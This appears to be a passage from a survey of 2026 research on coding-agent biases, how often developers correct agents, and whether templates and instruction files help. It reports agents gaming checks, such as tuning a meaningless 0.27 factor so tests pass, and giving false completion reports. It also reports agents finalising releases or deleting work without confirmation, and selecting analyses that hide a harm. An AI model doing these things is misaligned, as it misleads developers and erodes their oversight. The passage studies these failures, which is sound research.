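*GEAR* (Jeddi, Le and Karaimer, 2026) replaced greedy search with a population of designs. All three versions beat the hill-climbing baseline on the same computing budget, including one that made the change through written instructions alone. Both experiments concern how agents explore, and neither shows that a new workflow would make an agent's reports more honest or its confidence more accurate.

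### The same data under different labels

*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) kept the task fixed and changed only what the data were said to be about. The main experiment had 1,800 runs, divided among four agents and three subjects (medicine, elections and war). In the medical task, agents wrote and ran code to analyse synthetic records of 20,000 people and decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The exposure was labelled COVID-19 vaccination, "exposure X" or alcohol, but the numbers were the same each time, and in them the exposure was harmful.

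Yang had separately asked the agents to compare the three claims without any data. All four ranked alcohol as the most likely cause of cancer and vaccination as the least likely.

The result depended on which measures the agent adjusted for. An agent that adjusted only for people's health before the exposure would find the harm. An agent that also adjusted for medical visits and medication afterwards would find less harm, because the exposure can cause those. Yang also made a second set of records in which the exposure was harmless, but adjusting for the later measures made it look harmful.

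The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, agents concluded that the exposure was harmful when it was labeled "alcohol" than when it was labeled "vaccination".

| Agent | Exposure really harmful | Exposure really harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70 | 44 |
| GLM-5.2 | 88 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No effect | 6 |

A gap of this kind can be reasonable. By ordinary Bayesian reasoning, someone with good reason to doubt that vaccines cause throat cancer should ask for stronger evidence that they do. Yang examined how the agents worked to look for motivated reasoning, which means searching for or weighing evidence selectively to protect a belief.

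Claude chose an analysis with the later measures in 66% of vaccination runs when they hid a harm, and in none when they would have made one appear. For GLM-5.2 the figures were 72% and none. A consistent analyst who thought the later measures belonged in a vaccination study would include them in both cases. After Claude had run the correct analysis and found harm, it issued an average of 4.48 further commands if the label was vaccination and 1.08 if it was alcohol. When the same analysis showed no harm, the two averages were nearly equal.

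The alcohol runs fit motivated reasoning less well. An agent protecting its belief about alcohol should have used the later measures more often when they created a harm. Gemini did, using them in 12% of those runs and never otherwise, but GLM-5.2 used them in 20% of those runs and 40% otherwise. Yang calls the evidence for motivated reasoning suggestive, and it was weaker still in the other two subjects. The evidence that conclusions follow prior beliefs is much stronger. Even GPT-5.6 Sol showed this effect in the election task, where the agents estimated more manipulation under a Venezuelan label than under an American one.

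Only the label changed, so the workflow can't explain the gap, but it can affect the gap's size. When Yang added a sentence telling GLM-5.2 to estimate the exposure's total effect, the gap fell from 88 points to 72. It fell to 54 when the task materials also made clear that the later measures came after the exposure, so clearer instructions reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

### Ten models in one search task

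*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* gives a wider comparison of models within one workflow. The agents answered questions about small fictional worlds by searching for very short documents and choosing which to open. There was no coding. Each score compares two starting conditions for the same questions and documents:

- **Anchoring.** The rise in wrong answers chosen when the document supporting the wrong answer came first in the results, compared with the right one coming first.
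- **Sunk cost.** The fall in how often the agent switched to a productive line of search after ten dead-end steps, compared with ten neutral steps of similar length.
- **Confirmation bias.** The loss of accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it, compared with no suggestion.

| Model | Anchoring | Sunk cost | Confirmation bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 6.7 | 15.2 |
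| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 7.5 | −1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 8.0 | −2.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 15.0 | −2.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.6 (unreliable) | Not run | Excluded |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | 3.6 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 5.0 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 63.5 | 34.0 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 17.4 | 21.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.0 | 21.5 |

All figures are in percentage points. Too many of Fable 5's responses were missing for a reliable result. The small negative scores for confirmation bias do not show a detectable effect.

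The workflow was the same for every model, so the large differences within each column must come from the models. A wrong suggestion lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy by 43.5 points but did not measurably lower Claude Opus 5's. How the models received the evidence also mattered. When the researchers gave them all the relevant documents in full, with no searching, the effect of order became undetectable in nine of the ten. The searching agents in this test had only three tool calls and could answer from a snippet, so the comparison doesn't isolate which part of searching caused the order effect.

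The same model can also look unbiased in one test and badly biased in another. Yang's medical labels barely affected GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it lost 42 points when a user suggested a wrong answer. The two tests differ in whether the belief is the model's own or the user's. A user's suggestion may influence the model through deference instead of confirmation bias. Hypotheses that the agents produced themselves had smaller and less consistent effects.

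No model behaved detectably differently when the dead-end work was described as its own rather than someone else's. Psychologists have linked sunk-cost behaviour in people to personal responsibility for a failing course of action, so the agents' version probably has some other cause.

Wrong suggestions affected the models at different stages. The two GPT models found less of the contrary evidence in their searches. Qwen3-Next usually still found it but opened it less often. Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 mostly opened it but still gave more wrong answers. A workflow change that makes one model more accurate may make another less accurate. In an exploratory test, the researchers told the agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30.1 points, while MiniMax M2.5's fell by 10.5 points even though it opened contrary evidence more often.

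### Explanations from training

In a survey of reasoning errors, Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, trace cognitive biases in language models to three sources:

- **Training text.** Models learn from human writing, and human writing contains human errors of judgement.
- **Architecture.** Most language models read in one direction, so each word can draw only on the words before it. This may give some positions in a text extra influence, whatever is written there.
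- **Preference training.** Developers adjust models towards answers that human raters prefer, and the raters have biases of their own.

Song and colleagues cite studies for each source of bias, but those studies concern language models in general, so applying them to agents takes some guesswork. Training text probably explains why Yang's agents suspected alcohol, a well-documented cause of throat cancer. Preference training could explain why a user's wrong suggestion does more harm than the agent's own hypothesis. Architecture alone is a poor explanation for the anchoring in the search task, because order hardly mattered once the models had all the evidence. The agent experiments did not test any of these causes. Researchers could test the effect of preference training, for example, by running the same experiments on a model before and after it.

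Tang and colleagues suggest an explanation that bears more directly on false reports. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but it is harder to measure whether an agent followed the developer's rules or described its work honestly. Training may therefore reward working code and confident claims that the work is finished more than it rewards honesty. In their logs from February 2025 to April 2026, faulty code and wrong diagnoses made up a shrinking share of breakdowns, while broken constraints and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share. One would expect this shift if training mostly improved the behavior that could be measured.

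The share of false reports would also rise if other errors simply became rarer. Suppose 30 of 100 breakdowns are false reports. If 40 coding errors disappear, that share rises from 30% to 50%, although the number of false reports stays the same. The rate of breakdowns per developer message did fall over the period.

When Tang and colleagues analysed editor and command-line sessions separately, the rise in inaccurate self-reporting was not statistically significant in either group. Command-line sessions became more common later in the period, and inaccurate self-reports make up a larger share of their breakdowns, so the shift towards these sessions may explain part of the overall rise. The rise in broken constraints was significant in both groups.

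Tang and colleagues present the link to rewards as one possible explanation but did not test it. Their logs are poorly suited to testing it, because the model that labelled the causes could not determine one for about 48% of the inaccurate self-reports. Researchers could test it directly by training two copies of a model on the same coding tasks, rewarding only one for reports that match the action log, and comparing their later self-reports.

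## How often do people have to correct a coding agent?

At present, developers are usually the ones who notice these errors. The most quoted figure on the subject comes from Tang and colleagues, who found that 91.49% of visible resolutions required the developer to push back. We can't conclude from the study that people must correct nine in ten of an agent's errors.

### What the 91.49% covers

GPT-5.4 judged from the conversation whether anyone had resolved each of the 16,118 breakdowns in the catalogue and, if so, who. The episode counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

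| How the breakdown ended | Episodes | Share of visible resolutions | Share of all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent fixed it after pushback | 1,376 | 91.49% | 8.5% |
| Developer took over | 83 | 5.52% | 0.5% |
| Agent corrected itself | 45 | 2.99% | 0.3% |
| Not visible | 14,614 | – | 90.67% |

The 91.49% is a share of only 1,504 episodes, less than a tenth of the total. Developers report failures more readily than they confirm successes, so in many of the other breakdowns they may have seen the problem fixed and moved on to the next request.

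A bigger problem is that an error entered the dataset only if a developer objected to it. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors and fixes 80 before the developer sees the result. The developer objects to the other 20, and the agent visibly fixes ten of those. The dataset would then contain 20 breakdowns and ten visible resolutions. All ten resolutions came after pushback, so the headline figure would be 100%, even though the agent fixed most of its errors alone.

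Silent repairs by developers are missing too, because the 5.52% includes only developers who said in the chat that they had reverted, patched or finished the work themselves. *SWE-Touch* (2026), a benchmark in which users edit the code that an agent is working on, reports that 59.0% of sessions in the *SWE-chat* collection contain changes attributed to the user. Many of those edits were probably new work, but a count based on conversations would miss any unmentioned repairs among them.

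Agents corrected themselves far more often when the error was a malformed command. Tang and colleagues report that they did so in 20.21% of these episodes, which probably counts only those with a visible resolution, since 19 of 94 would give this percentage. The rate can't apply to all of the roughly 460 episodes, because that would mean about 93 self-corrections, and the whole dataset has only 45.

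The rate is probably higher because a command line returns an error message at once, whereas a false claim that the work is finished produces none. In the PowerShell episode from the catalogue, the developer gave the agent the error message, and the agent then ran its two commands separately. That counts as a fix after pushback, although a harness that ran the command itself could have returned the same message.

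The 2.99% figure for self-corrections is only a rough estimate, because GPT-5.4 labelled who resolved each problem and its labels matched the human ones in 88% of a sample of 34 episodes. An error rate of 12% would affect about 180 of the 1,504 resolutions, four times the number of recorded self-corrections.

### What a breakdown costs

In 90.50% of episodes, the breakdown wasted the developer's effort and reduced their trust but did not damage the project. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as when an agent finalised a release without confirmation, or rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work.

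Severity was the least reliable label. In a sample of 100, GPT-5.4 matched the answer two people had agreed on 64% of the time, and those two people had initially agreed 71% of the time. When Claude Opus 4.8 repeated the analysis on 500 sessions, the two models often differed over whether an episode had only wasted effort or had also caused minor damage. Both put serious damage below 2%, a much looser limit than 0.07%.

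Developers were catching errors before they spread, so Tang and colleagues do not take the low rate of damage as evidence that the agents are safe. In command-line sessions, where developers tend to delegate larger tasks, 7.82% of the episodes with damage affected something outside the project, compared with 1.60% in editors. The study did not measure how long corrections took, so a correction could be anything from a one-line reminder to several hours of rework.

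### How often developers object

Calculating how often people correct agents requires counting the messages without objections too. The September 2026 version of *SWE-chat*, with almost 18,000 sessions, makes this possible. Developers pushed back in 45.7% of turns with Claude Code and interrupted the agent in 4.5%, which together is about half of all turns. The often-cited figures of 41% and 5% come from the April version, which had about 6,000 sessions.

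*SWE-chat* counts a message as pushback if the user resists, corrects, redirects or takes over from the agent. That includes complaints that the code doesn't work, but also users changing their own requirements. The instructions to the labelling model give "on second thought, skip the tests" as an example of a correction. Supplying information that the agent lacked can count as well, so the pushback figures do not mean that the agent was wrong half the time.

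*SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users from recorded sessions, has a narrower definition. It counts only reactions against the agent's work or claims, so adding information that the agent could not have had does not count. However, it also includes questions that cast doubt on the agent's choices, whereas *SWE-chat* treats "why did you use a list here?" as a normal part of the work.

The labels came from a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. Its labels for whether a message was pushback matched the human answer in 79 of 100 cases, while two people working separately agreed on 94% of messages. If all 21 errors went in the same direction, the measured share would be off by 21 percentage points. Some of the errors probably cancel out, but *SWE-chat* advises against taking these labels at face value.

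The definition of a correction makes an even larger difference. Tang and colleagues found 0.051 breakdowns per developer message at the command line (about one in twenty) and 0.132 in editors (about one in eight). Their command-line data include 5,785 sessions from *SWE-chat*, so the two studies overlap. But Tang and colleagues count a breakdown only if it materially impeded the work, and only once, however many messages the developer writes about it. They also discarded nearly half of the records from their first pass. Depending on what counts as a correction, developers at the command line correct agents in anywhere from one message in twenty to almost one in two.

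Frequent pushback can accompany useful work. A model that rated the success of *SWE-chat* sessions from 0 to 100 gave 87.5% of them at least 50. Human raters' scores averaged at least 50 for 88 of 100 sessions. These ratings probably overstate success, because the collection misses sessions whose output the developer abandoned entirely. The average rating was 73.2, but it would be 58.6 if abandoned sessions made up 20% of the total and each scored zero.

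Developers often stepped in before the agent had changed anything. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to leave planning mode, although this made up only 0.1% of its actions overall. The developer had usually seen the plan and wanted something else. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, so developers mostly had to spot misunderstandings themselves.

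### How much of the code survives

Developers can also correct an agent silently, by discarding its code. *SWE-chat* replayed the agents' edits and checked which lines remained in the commit, the saved set of changes. In the September version, 59.4% of the lines survived, compared with 44.3% in the April version. Excluding lines that the agent itself rewrote before the commit, the survival rate was 65.4%.

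Developers deleted 29.8% of the lines the agents produced. In a manual check of 100 deletions, the deleted code did not reappear in the commit in any form in 92 cases. But developers may delete code because their plans changed rather than because it was wrong, and the code they keep may contain errors.

Between the two versions, the number of repositories grew from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 68.8%. Because the figures describe different groups of developers and agents, the rise since April may not mean that agents now write better code.

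In "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of the agent's lines survived, compared with 55.9% in sessions where the developer also wrote some of the code. *SWE-chat* could not determine whether the rate was higher because the agents had produced what these developers wanted or because the developers had checked the code less carefully.

### Fewer breakdowns, but repeated ones

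The number of breakdowns per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Tang and colleagues' fitted trend line drops by 0.000264 a day, or about 0.12 over the period, which is roughly one fewer breakdown in every eight messages. Growing use of the command line, where the rate is lower, may explain some of the drop. But if the rates in editors and on the command line had each stayed at their average, even a complete switch from editors to the command line would have lowered the overall rate by only about 0.08.

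Broken constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the remaining errors. Ordinary tests often don't detect these, so a person may have to catch them.

The share of turns in which developers pushed back in *SWE-chat* stayed roughly level from January to September 2026. Developers may have given agents harder work as the agents improved, or much of the pushback may be steering that would continue even with a better agent.

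Breakdowns were also more common in sessions that followed one with a breakdown (51.9% against 33.6%). One possible reason is that a correction made in conversation may be lost when the session ends, unless someone has recorded it where the agent will look.

### Errors that only an expert caught

Automatic tests catch many errors without a person, but code can pass them and still need correction. METR (2025), which evaluates AI systems, tested an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on real software issues. The agent passed the project maintainers' tests on 38% of them, but when METR reviewed a subset of its submissions by hand, it found none that could be merged unchanged. That model is now old, but in a more recent project even a demanding set of tests missed an error.

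In *Physics Is All You Need?*, Nhat-Minh Nguyen describes supervising Claude Code as it wrote a program to predict how galaxies cluster. The work took 12 days and 57 sessions and produced about 2,100 lines of code. An established program supplied reference answers, so the agent could check its numbers throughout. Nguyen recorded 15 problems. By his count, the agent solved ten alone, and he sped up its work on two others by noticing that some values were the wrong size. The remaining three required his knowledge of physics.

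The first of these was a wrong design. The reference program contained two methods, and the agent had chosen the simpler one, which treats a certain blurring of the galaxy pattern as equal in all directions. Some of the required predictions depend on the direction of view, so no adjustment to the simpler method could get them all right. The agent spent 33 sessions trying, with errors between 8% and 86%. When Nguyen asked it to consider whether the whole design was wrong, it reaffirmed the design. After he named the missing physical effect, the agent implemented his redesign in one session, and the errors fell to about 2% or less.

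The agent then tried to remove the remaining error by searching for a number to multiply one term by. It found that 0.27 brought every result within 1% of the reference, and committed the change. All the tests passed. A written rule prohibited "fudge factors", but the agent treated 0.27 as an ordinary parameter. When Nguyen asked what the number corresponded to in the theory, the agent confirmed that it corresponded to nothing. The agent had tuned the number to one set of cosmological conditions, and it would have given wrong predictions under others.

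Nguyen's second essential intervention was to reject this number, and the third was to identify the correct formula. The correction took three lines of code and needed no tuned number.

These three problems were a fifth of the total, but the first took up more than half of the sessions. A count of corrections gives that problem the same weight as a misplaced unit, and it doesn't measure how long the agent can work in the wrong direction before anyone steps in. Nguyen suggests that a person review the work after about five to ten sessions without steady improvement. He estimates that this would have caught the design problem at around session 30 instead of session 56.

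The case can't show how often agents in general need an expert. Nguyen intervened only after several sessions without progress, so he had little chance to see when his advice would have been worse than the agent's own approach, which he acknowledges as selection bias. The development log did not record who proposed each fix, so he relied on his memory and on the agent's review of its session logs. The appendix marks 11 events as autonomous instead of ten, and one of the 11 is the introduction of the 0.27.

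### When people read less

People can correct only the mistakes they notice. Claude Code traditionally asked for permission before running commands or editing files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this leads to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so a careful reviewer might approve nearly as many. Measuring inattention would require knowing how many of the harmful requests people approve.

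Auto mode, which lets Claude work with fewer interruptions, is now the default on most plans. Anthropic says it matched or outperformed manual review on every measure the company tested. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own product, and it concerns whether Claude should be allowed to act. A system that blocks dangerous commands may still let through a harmless one that does the wrong task.

The Decoder, reporting on Anthropic's usage data, says that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom. But Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that interruptions rose with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%. Experienced users may still be supervising the agent by watching it work and stepping in when something looks wrong, instead of approving every action beforehand.

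Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) are less optimistic in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about the "irony of automation", that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. The paper relies on earlier research rather than a new experiment. Some of that research concerns tasks such as essay writing, but the programming studies are more directly relevant. In one, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

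Both shortcuts can fail. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, agents dropped more than a quarter of their planned steps on average, and Nguyen's agent produced a meaningless number that passed every test. A developer who reads only the plan, the test result and the final message may have no reason to object.

There is some evidence that errors escape in this way. Developers in *SWE-chat* pushed back about as often when vibe coding as when they wrote some of the code themselves, but this evidently did not keep security problems out of the committed code. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security problems per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded commits, compared with 0.15 in commits that developers and agents had written together. The projects and tasks may have differed between the two groups, and a single scanner rule produced a third of all the warnings.

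Complaints could therefore fall because agents improve or because developers pay less attention. Mitchell and colleagues worry that training could make the problem worse. If companies treat approval as a sign of success and tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, training may reward agents for confident summaries and easily skimmed plans. They present this feedback loop as a possibility and do not test it.

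They also suggest measuring attention directly by planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches. If a reviewer caught half of the planted errors and also found 100 real ones, the output would contain about 200 real errors in total. This estimate would work only if the planted errors were as hard to notice as the real ones.

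## Do written instructions and templates reduce the biases?

Developers who keep making the same correction often write it down for the agent. Some write a standing rule, such as "Never claim success without running the tests", in an instruction file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads at the start of each session. Others write a warning that names a bias, such as "Do not be overconfident". A template is more specific. It is a form that the agent fills in with particular content at a particular moment, such as the exact test command before it says it has finished.

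Standing rules, warnings and templates all reach the agent as text, so they can work only by changing what the model writes next. By the end of a long session, a standing rule may be far back in the context window or missing from the harness's summary. A warning can come at the right moment, but it doesn't tell the agent what to do differently, and an agent that can't recognise its own overconfidence can't easily correct it. A template presents the requirement when it matters. If the agent has to fill in some fields before starting work, such as the expected result, it also has to commit to a prediction before it knows the outcome. A developer can also spot a blank field more easily than a fact missing from a paragraph.

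### A completion message rewritten as a form

Consider again the agent that planned to read auth.ts, edit it and run the tests, but stopped after the edit. Its message was "I fixed the login check in auth.ts and ran the tests." A developer could ask it to fill in this form instead:

| Field | Accurate entry | Bias it targets | Empty entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command run since the last edit | None | Unverified claims | "Ran the full test suite" |
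| Output of that command | None | Unverified claims | "All tests pass" |
| What I did not check | Whether the edit fixes the login check, and whether other code that uses auth.ts still works | Overconfidence | "Nothing significant" |
| Departures from the plan | Skipped the planned test run | Narrative drift | "None" |

Ideally, an agent about to write "None" in the first field would go back and run the tests. But it could also complete the form with entries like those in the last column, and a developer who skims the form might mistake it for a careful report.

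The first two fields are harder to fill with empty answers if the form asks for the exact command and output, copied word for word. A developer or a program can check these against the action log in case the agent invented them. The third field is the easiest to evade, because nobody has a list of everything the agent could have checked. Requiring at least one entry would rule out "Nothing significant", but the agent might then list something trivial. The fourth field works only if the agent still has its original plan, so the form should include a copy. Otherwise the agent may reconstruct a plan that matches its report.

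### Templates that require evidence before a verdict

The strongest controlled test of a template concerns judgements about code, not reports of finished work. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, asked agents whether two patches for the same bug would pass and fail the same tests. The agents could read the project but not run it. In one condition, they reasoned freely and answered yes or no. In the other, they had to fill in a template:

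1. State what each patch changes and what the tests check.
2. Trace each relevant test through both patches and predict whether it will pass.
3. Name a test that the patches would not both pass or fail, or explain why there is none.
4. Give the verdict.

One pair of patches changed how Django, a framework for building websites, writes two-digit years. The first called a function named "format". When the agent reasoned freely, it assumed this was Python's built-in function and judged the patches equivalent. With the template, it looked up the function and found that the file defined its own "format", which expects a date and would crash when given a number.

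Claude Opus 4.5 judged 170 pairs, which Ugare and Chandra had selected to be difficult. Its accuracy rose from 78.2% to 88.8% with the template. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Free reasoning | Template |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent pairs judged correctly | 78 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
| Non-equivalent pairs judged correctly | 55 of 70 | 58 of 70 |
| Average number of steps | 10.1 | 28.2 |

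Most of the improvement came from equivalent pairs that the agent had previously judged non-equivalent because of differences that did not matter. The number of non-equivalent pairs it wrongly accepted as equivalent fell only from 15 to 12. Accepting such a pair is the error most like approving a broken fix, so the template improved accuracy without making the agent much less likely to approve faulty code.

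In a second test, the agents compared 200 patches with the correct solutions. The template raised accuracy from 87.0% to 93.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 84.5% to 91.5% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5. Results on other tasks depended more on the model. On 15 questions about code, Opus improved from 78.3% to 87.0%, while Sonnet barely changed, from 84.2% to 84.8%. The agents also had to locate 90 bugs. With the template, Opus found every faulty place within its first five guesses for 47.8% of the bugs, up from 43.3%, while Sonnet fell from 31.1% to 30.0%.

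The template also made the agents work longer, as the adversarial review prompt did in Kaddour and colleagues' study. Opus took about 2.8 times as many steps on the difficult pairs. An agent that reasoned freely for 28 steps might have improved too, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the template itself and how much from the extra effort.

Ugare and Chandra claim that an agent using the template cannot skip cases or make unsupported claims, but their own analysis of its errors contradicts this. Agents still assumed what some functions did without tracing them, and guessed the behaviour of outside libraries from their names. In one case, an agent had to decide whether a program needed a particular check. It traced five functions and found a situation that seemed to require the check. It missed that later code already handled that situation, so the completed template made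 a wrong answer look well supported.

### Rules written into the plan

*ZORO* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a developer's rules move from an instruction file into the agent's plan. Zoro, a program that works alongside a coding agent, has a language model rewrite the agent's plan so that each step lists the rules that apply to it. If the developer marks a rule as strict, the agent must submit evidence that it followed the rule, such as the relevant code, before it can mark the step complete. If it tries to move on without that evidence, it gets an error message naming the rule.

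In Ma and colleagues' illustration, a developer requires that every change to a database's structure also include an update to the existing data. The agent changes only the structure and tries to start the next step. Zoro blocks it, and the agent then writes a script to update the data, tests it and submits the result as evidence.

The controlled evaluation used nine programming tasks in two applications that the researchers had built. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted each task once under each of four conditions, for 36 sessions in all. Two software engineers graded the results and counted a rule as broken if the agent violated it even once.

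| Condition | Rules followed | Features completed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in AGENTS.md only | 51% | 64% |
| Rules in AGENTS.md; agent marks each step complete | 55% | 65% |
| As above, with rules also written into the plan | 68% | 61% |
| As above, with evidence required | 80% | 77% |

The full system was significantly better at following the rules than each of the other conditions. The effect of text alone is less certain. Writing the rules into the plan was significantly better than leaving them in AGENTS.md. But the second and third rows are a fairer comparison because they differ only in the plan, and the 13-percentage-point difference between them was not significant. The differences in features completed were not significant either. The graders agreed almost perfectly on which rules the agent had followed, but they also read the chat histories, which probably revealed the condition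 they were grading.

Zoro helped most with process rules, which govern what an agent does while it works, such as asking before a destructive action. Agents followed 35% of these with AGENTS.md alone and 87% with the full system. For rules about the code itself, the figures were 59% and 75%. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents can pick up coding conventions from existing code, but not process rules, because the code doesn't show them. "Run the tests before claiming success" is a process rule, so this approach may help reduce false reports. However, the 87% depends on a program that can stop the agent from proceeding, as well as on better-placed text. The full system also used about four times as many tokens, the units of text that models process.

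Ma and colleagues found that many of the remaining failures came from ambiguous rules or loopholes, because agents tended to follow rules to the letter. Twelve experienced developers later tried the full system on two tasks each. One developer prohibited showing users' personal information, and the agent left out a customer identifier that she did not consider personal. On the first task, agents followed 60 of the 77 rules that the developers chose to enforce. On the second, after the developers revised some of the wording, agents followed 84 of 89. The revisions may not explain the whole increase, because the study had no comparison group and the tasks and many of the rules were different.

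The evidence that an agent submits can also be wrong or irrelevant, and Ma and colleagues warn that trusting it too much can give developers false confidence. A form intended to help developers check the work could therefore lead them to skip checking it. One participant said that with such proof, "you don't have to look inside the codebase".

### Instruction files and completed tasks

Two experiments tested instruction files by adding and removing them. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 from smaller projects whose developers had written instruction files. The developers' files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4%, and files generated by a language model lowered it slightly, but neither change was statistically significant. The generated files also increased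 costs by 20% to 23%.

The agents did respond to the files. With an instruction file present, they ran more tests, searched more and read more of the project. They used uv, a tool for managing Python software, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. Part of this difference may come from the projects themselves, since those whose files mention uv are more likely to depend on it.

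*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no improvement in a test of two agents, whether they always received the full AGENTS.md or looked up guidance as needed. It attributes the agents' failures to a lack of programming skill, not of knowledge about the project.

A file can therefore change how an agent works without making its code correct more often. This could still reduce false reports, because if an agent runs more tests, its log should support more of its claims about them. Gloaguen and colleagues did not compare the agents' claims with their logs, so they did not measure this benefit.

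### Warnings that name a bias

*Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering* tested a general warning on the paired dilemmas of the PROBE-SWE benchmark. The researchers counted how often a biased cue, such as a mention of an option's earlier success, changed a model's choice. They tested six inexpensive models for eight biases, including anchoring and overconfidence.

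Telling the models, "Make sure your reasoning is not influenced by any cognitive bias" did not significantly reduce the effect of any single bias. Neither did describing them as unbiased engineers, asking them to reason in steps, or asking them to explain why their decisions might be biased.

A different approach reduced the models' overall sensitivity to the cues by an average of 51%. Before asking for a decision, the researchers had the model write down the engineering principles that the dilemma depended on, then added them to the prompt. One such principle is that requirements with a greater effect on security take precedence over improvements in speed. Unlike a warning to avoid bias, a principle like this gives the model a way to choose between the options.

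This result supports templates that require specific content, but only indirectly. The models chose between two written options and did no agent work, and the researchers do not claim that the results apply to the most capable models. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* did test agents, and found that an instruction to search for contrary evidence helped one model and harmed another.

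*Self-Adaptive Cognitive Debiasing for Large Language Models in Decision-Making* (2025) found that existing debiasing prompts worked well when a task contained one bias but poorly when it contained several. Its own method, in which the model identifies the biases present, analyses them and then removes them from the prompt, produced higher average accuracy on general decision tasks. A long coding session may well contain several biases, but the method, like any warning, doesn't help with those the model fails to recognise.

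### Templates and contracts in use

Safdar and Saadeldin used a template for log entries throughout their ten-week experiment with a research agent. Its seven fields were the title, the motivation, the basis in the literature, the exact change, the budget, the result and whether the agent had kept the change. The agent filled in the motivation, literature, change and budget before it submitted an experiment, so it had to explain its choice before it knew the result. It reread the log in later sessions and used it to make new proposals.

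Safdar and Saadeldin briefly removed the template to save tokens and report that this "measurably degraded decision quality", but they give no measurement and ran no controlled comparison. If decisions did get worse, the cause may have been poorer notes rather than less careful reasoning at the time, because the log was the agent's only memory between sessions.

The literature field required the agent to cite an earlier result or state that the idea was its own extrapolation. The second option is good design because it lets an agent without a source fill in the field honestly. Safdar and Saadeldin believe the requirement encouraged more substantial proposals, but they made two other changes at the same time.

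Another part of their form had less effect. In the final phase, the agent had to assess the novelty of its proposal in every entry, but it still made its run of five failed variations on one successful design. Evidently, it could complete the assessment without proposing anything very new.

Developers have also written what one of them calls "behavioral contracts". *Recommend A, implement A*, an essay on that developer's personal blog, describes an AI assistant that recommended putting the date in each file name, which would prevent two articles from clashing by accident. The assistant instead wrote code that detected clashes and let the user override the warning. The developer added a rule to CLAUDE.md that the assistant must implement the option it recommends and confirm that it has done so before marking a task complete.

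The developer still catches the assistant departing from its recommendations, but says that corrections are now quicker because one sentence pointing to the agreed rule replaces another argument about the design. The essay gives no counts from before or after the change. Even if the developer is right, the contract may have made each correction quicker without reducing the number needed.

### Will an agent follow a template that is only text?

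Agents often break explicit instructions, and broken constraints made up 38.33% of the breakdowns in Tang and colleagues' catalogue. A template is also an explicit instruction, so an agent could ignore it or fill it in without doing the work.

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, collected 621 versions of instruction files from real projects and 6,541 commits made by agents. They had a language model write small programs to check whether each commit did what the relevant instructions required. Agents complied more often than not, but they followed some instructions consistently and others almost never, so an average compliance rate is a poor guide to whether an agent will follow a particular rule. The method covers only instructions whose effects are visible in the changed files, which excludes a rule against claiming success without testing.

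*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on rules that open-source projects set for contributions made with AI. Without reminders, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 verified its work as required 42% of the time, and one using DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so 54%. Much of this checking was probably habit rather than obedience to the rule, since the four agents together opened the file containing the project's policy in only 12 of 347 runs.

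Reminding the agents of a rule, or quoting it in the prompt, helped when the rule required an extra step. Three of the four agents became more likely to disclose that AI had produced the contribution. Sonnet's disclosure rate rose from 37% to 77% when the prompt quoted the rule. But no agent obeyed rules to refuse the work or hand it over to a person, and reminders and quotations made no difference to whether agents handed it over.

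Agents may also follow a rule less reliably later in a session. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) varied the size and structure of instruction files, the position of a target rule and conflicts between files. It found evidence that size and conflicts had little effect within the ranges tested. But compliance tended to fall as the agent wrote more code, and the paper recommends repeating important rules during the session. The target rule was deliberately trivial, so compliance with more demanding rules might decline at a different rate.

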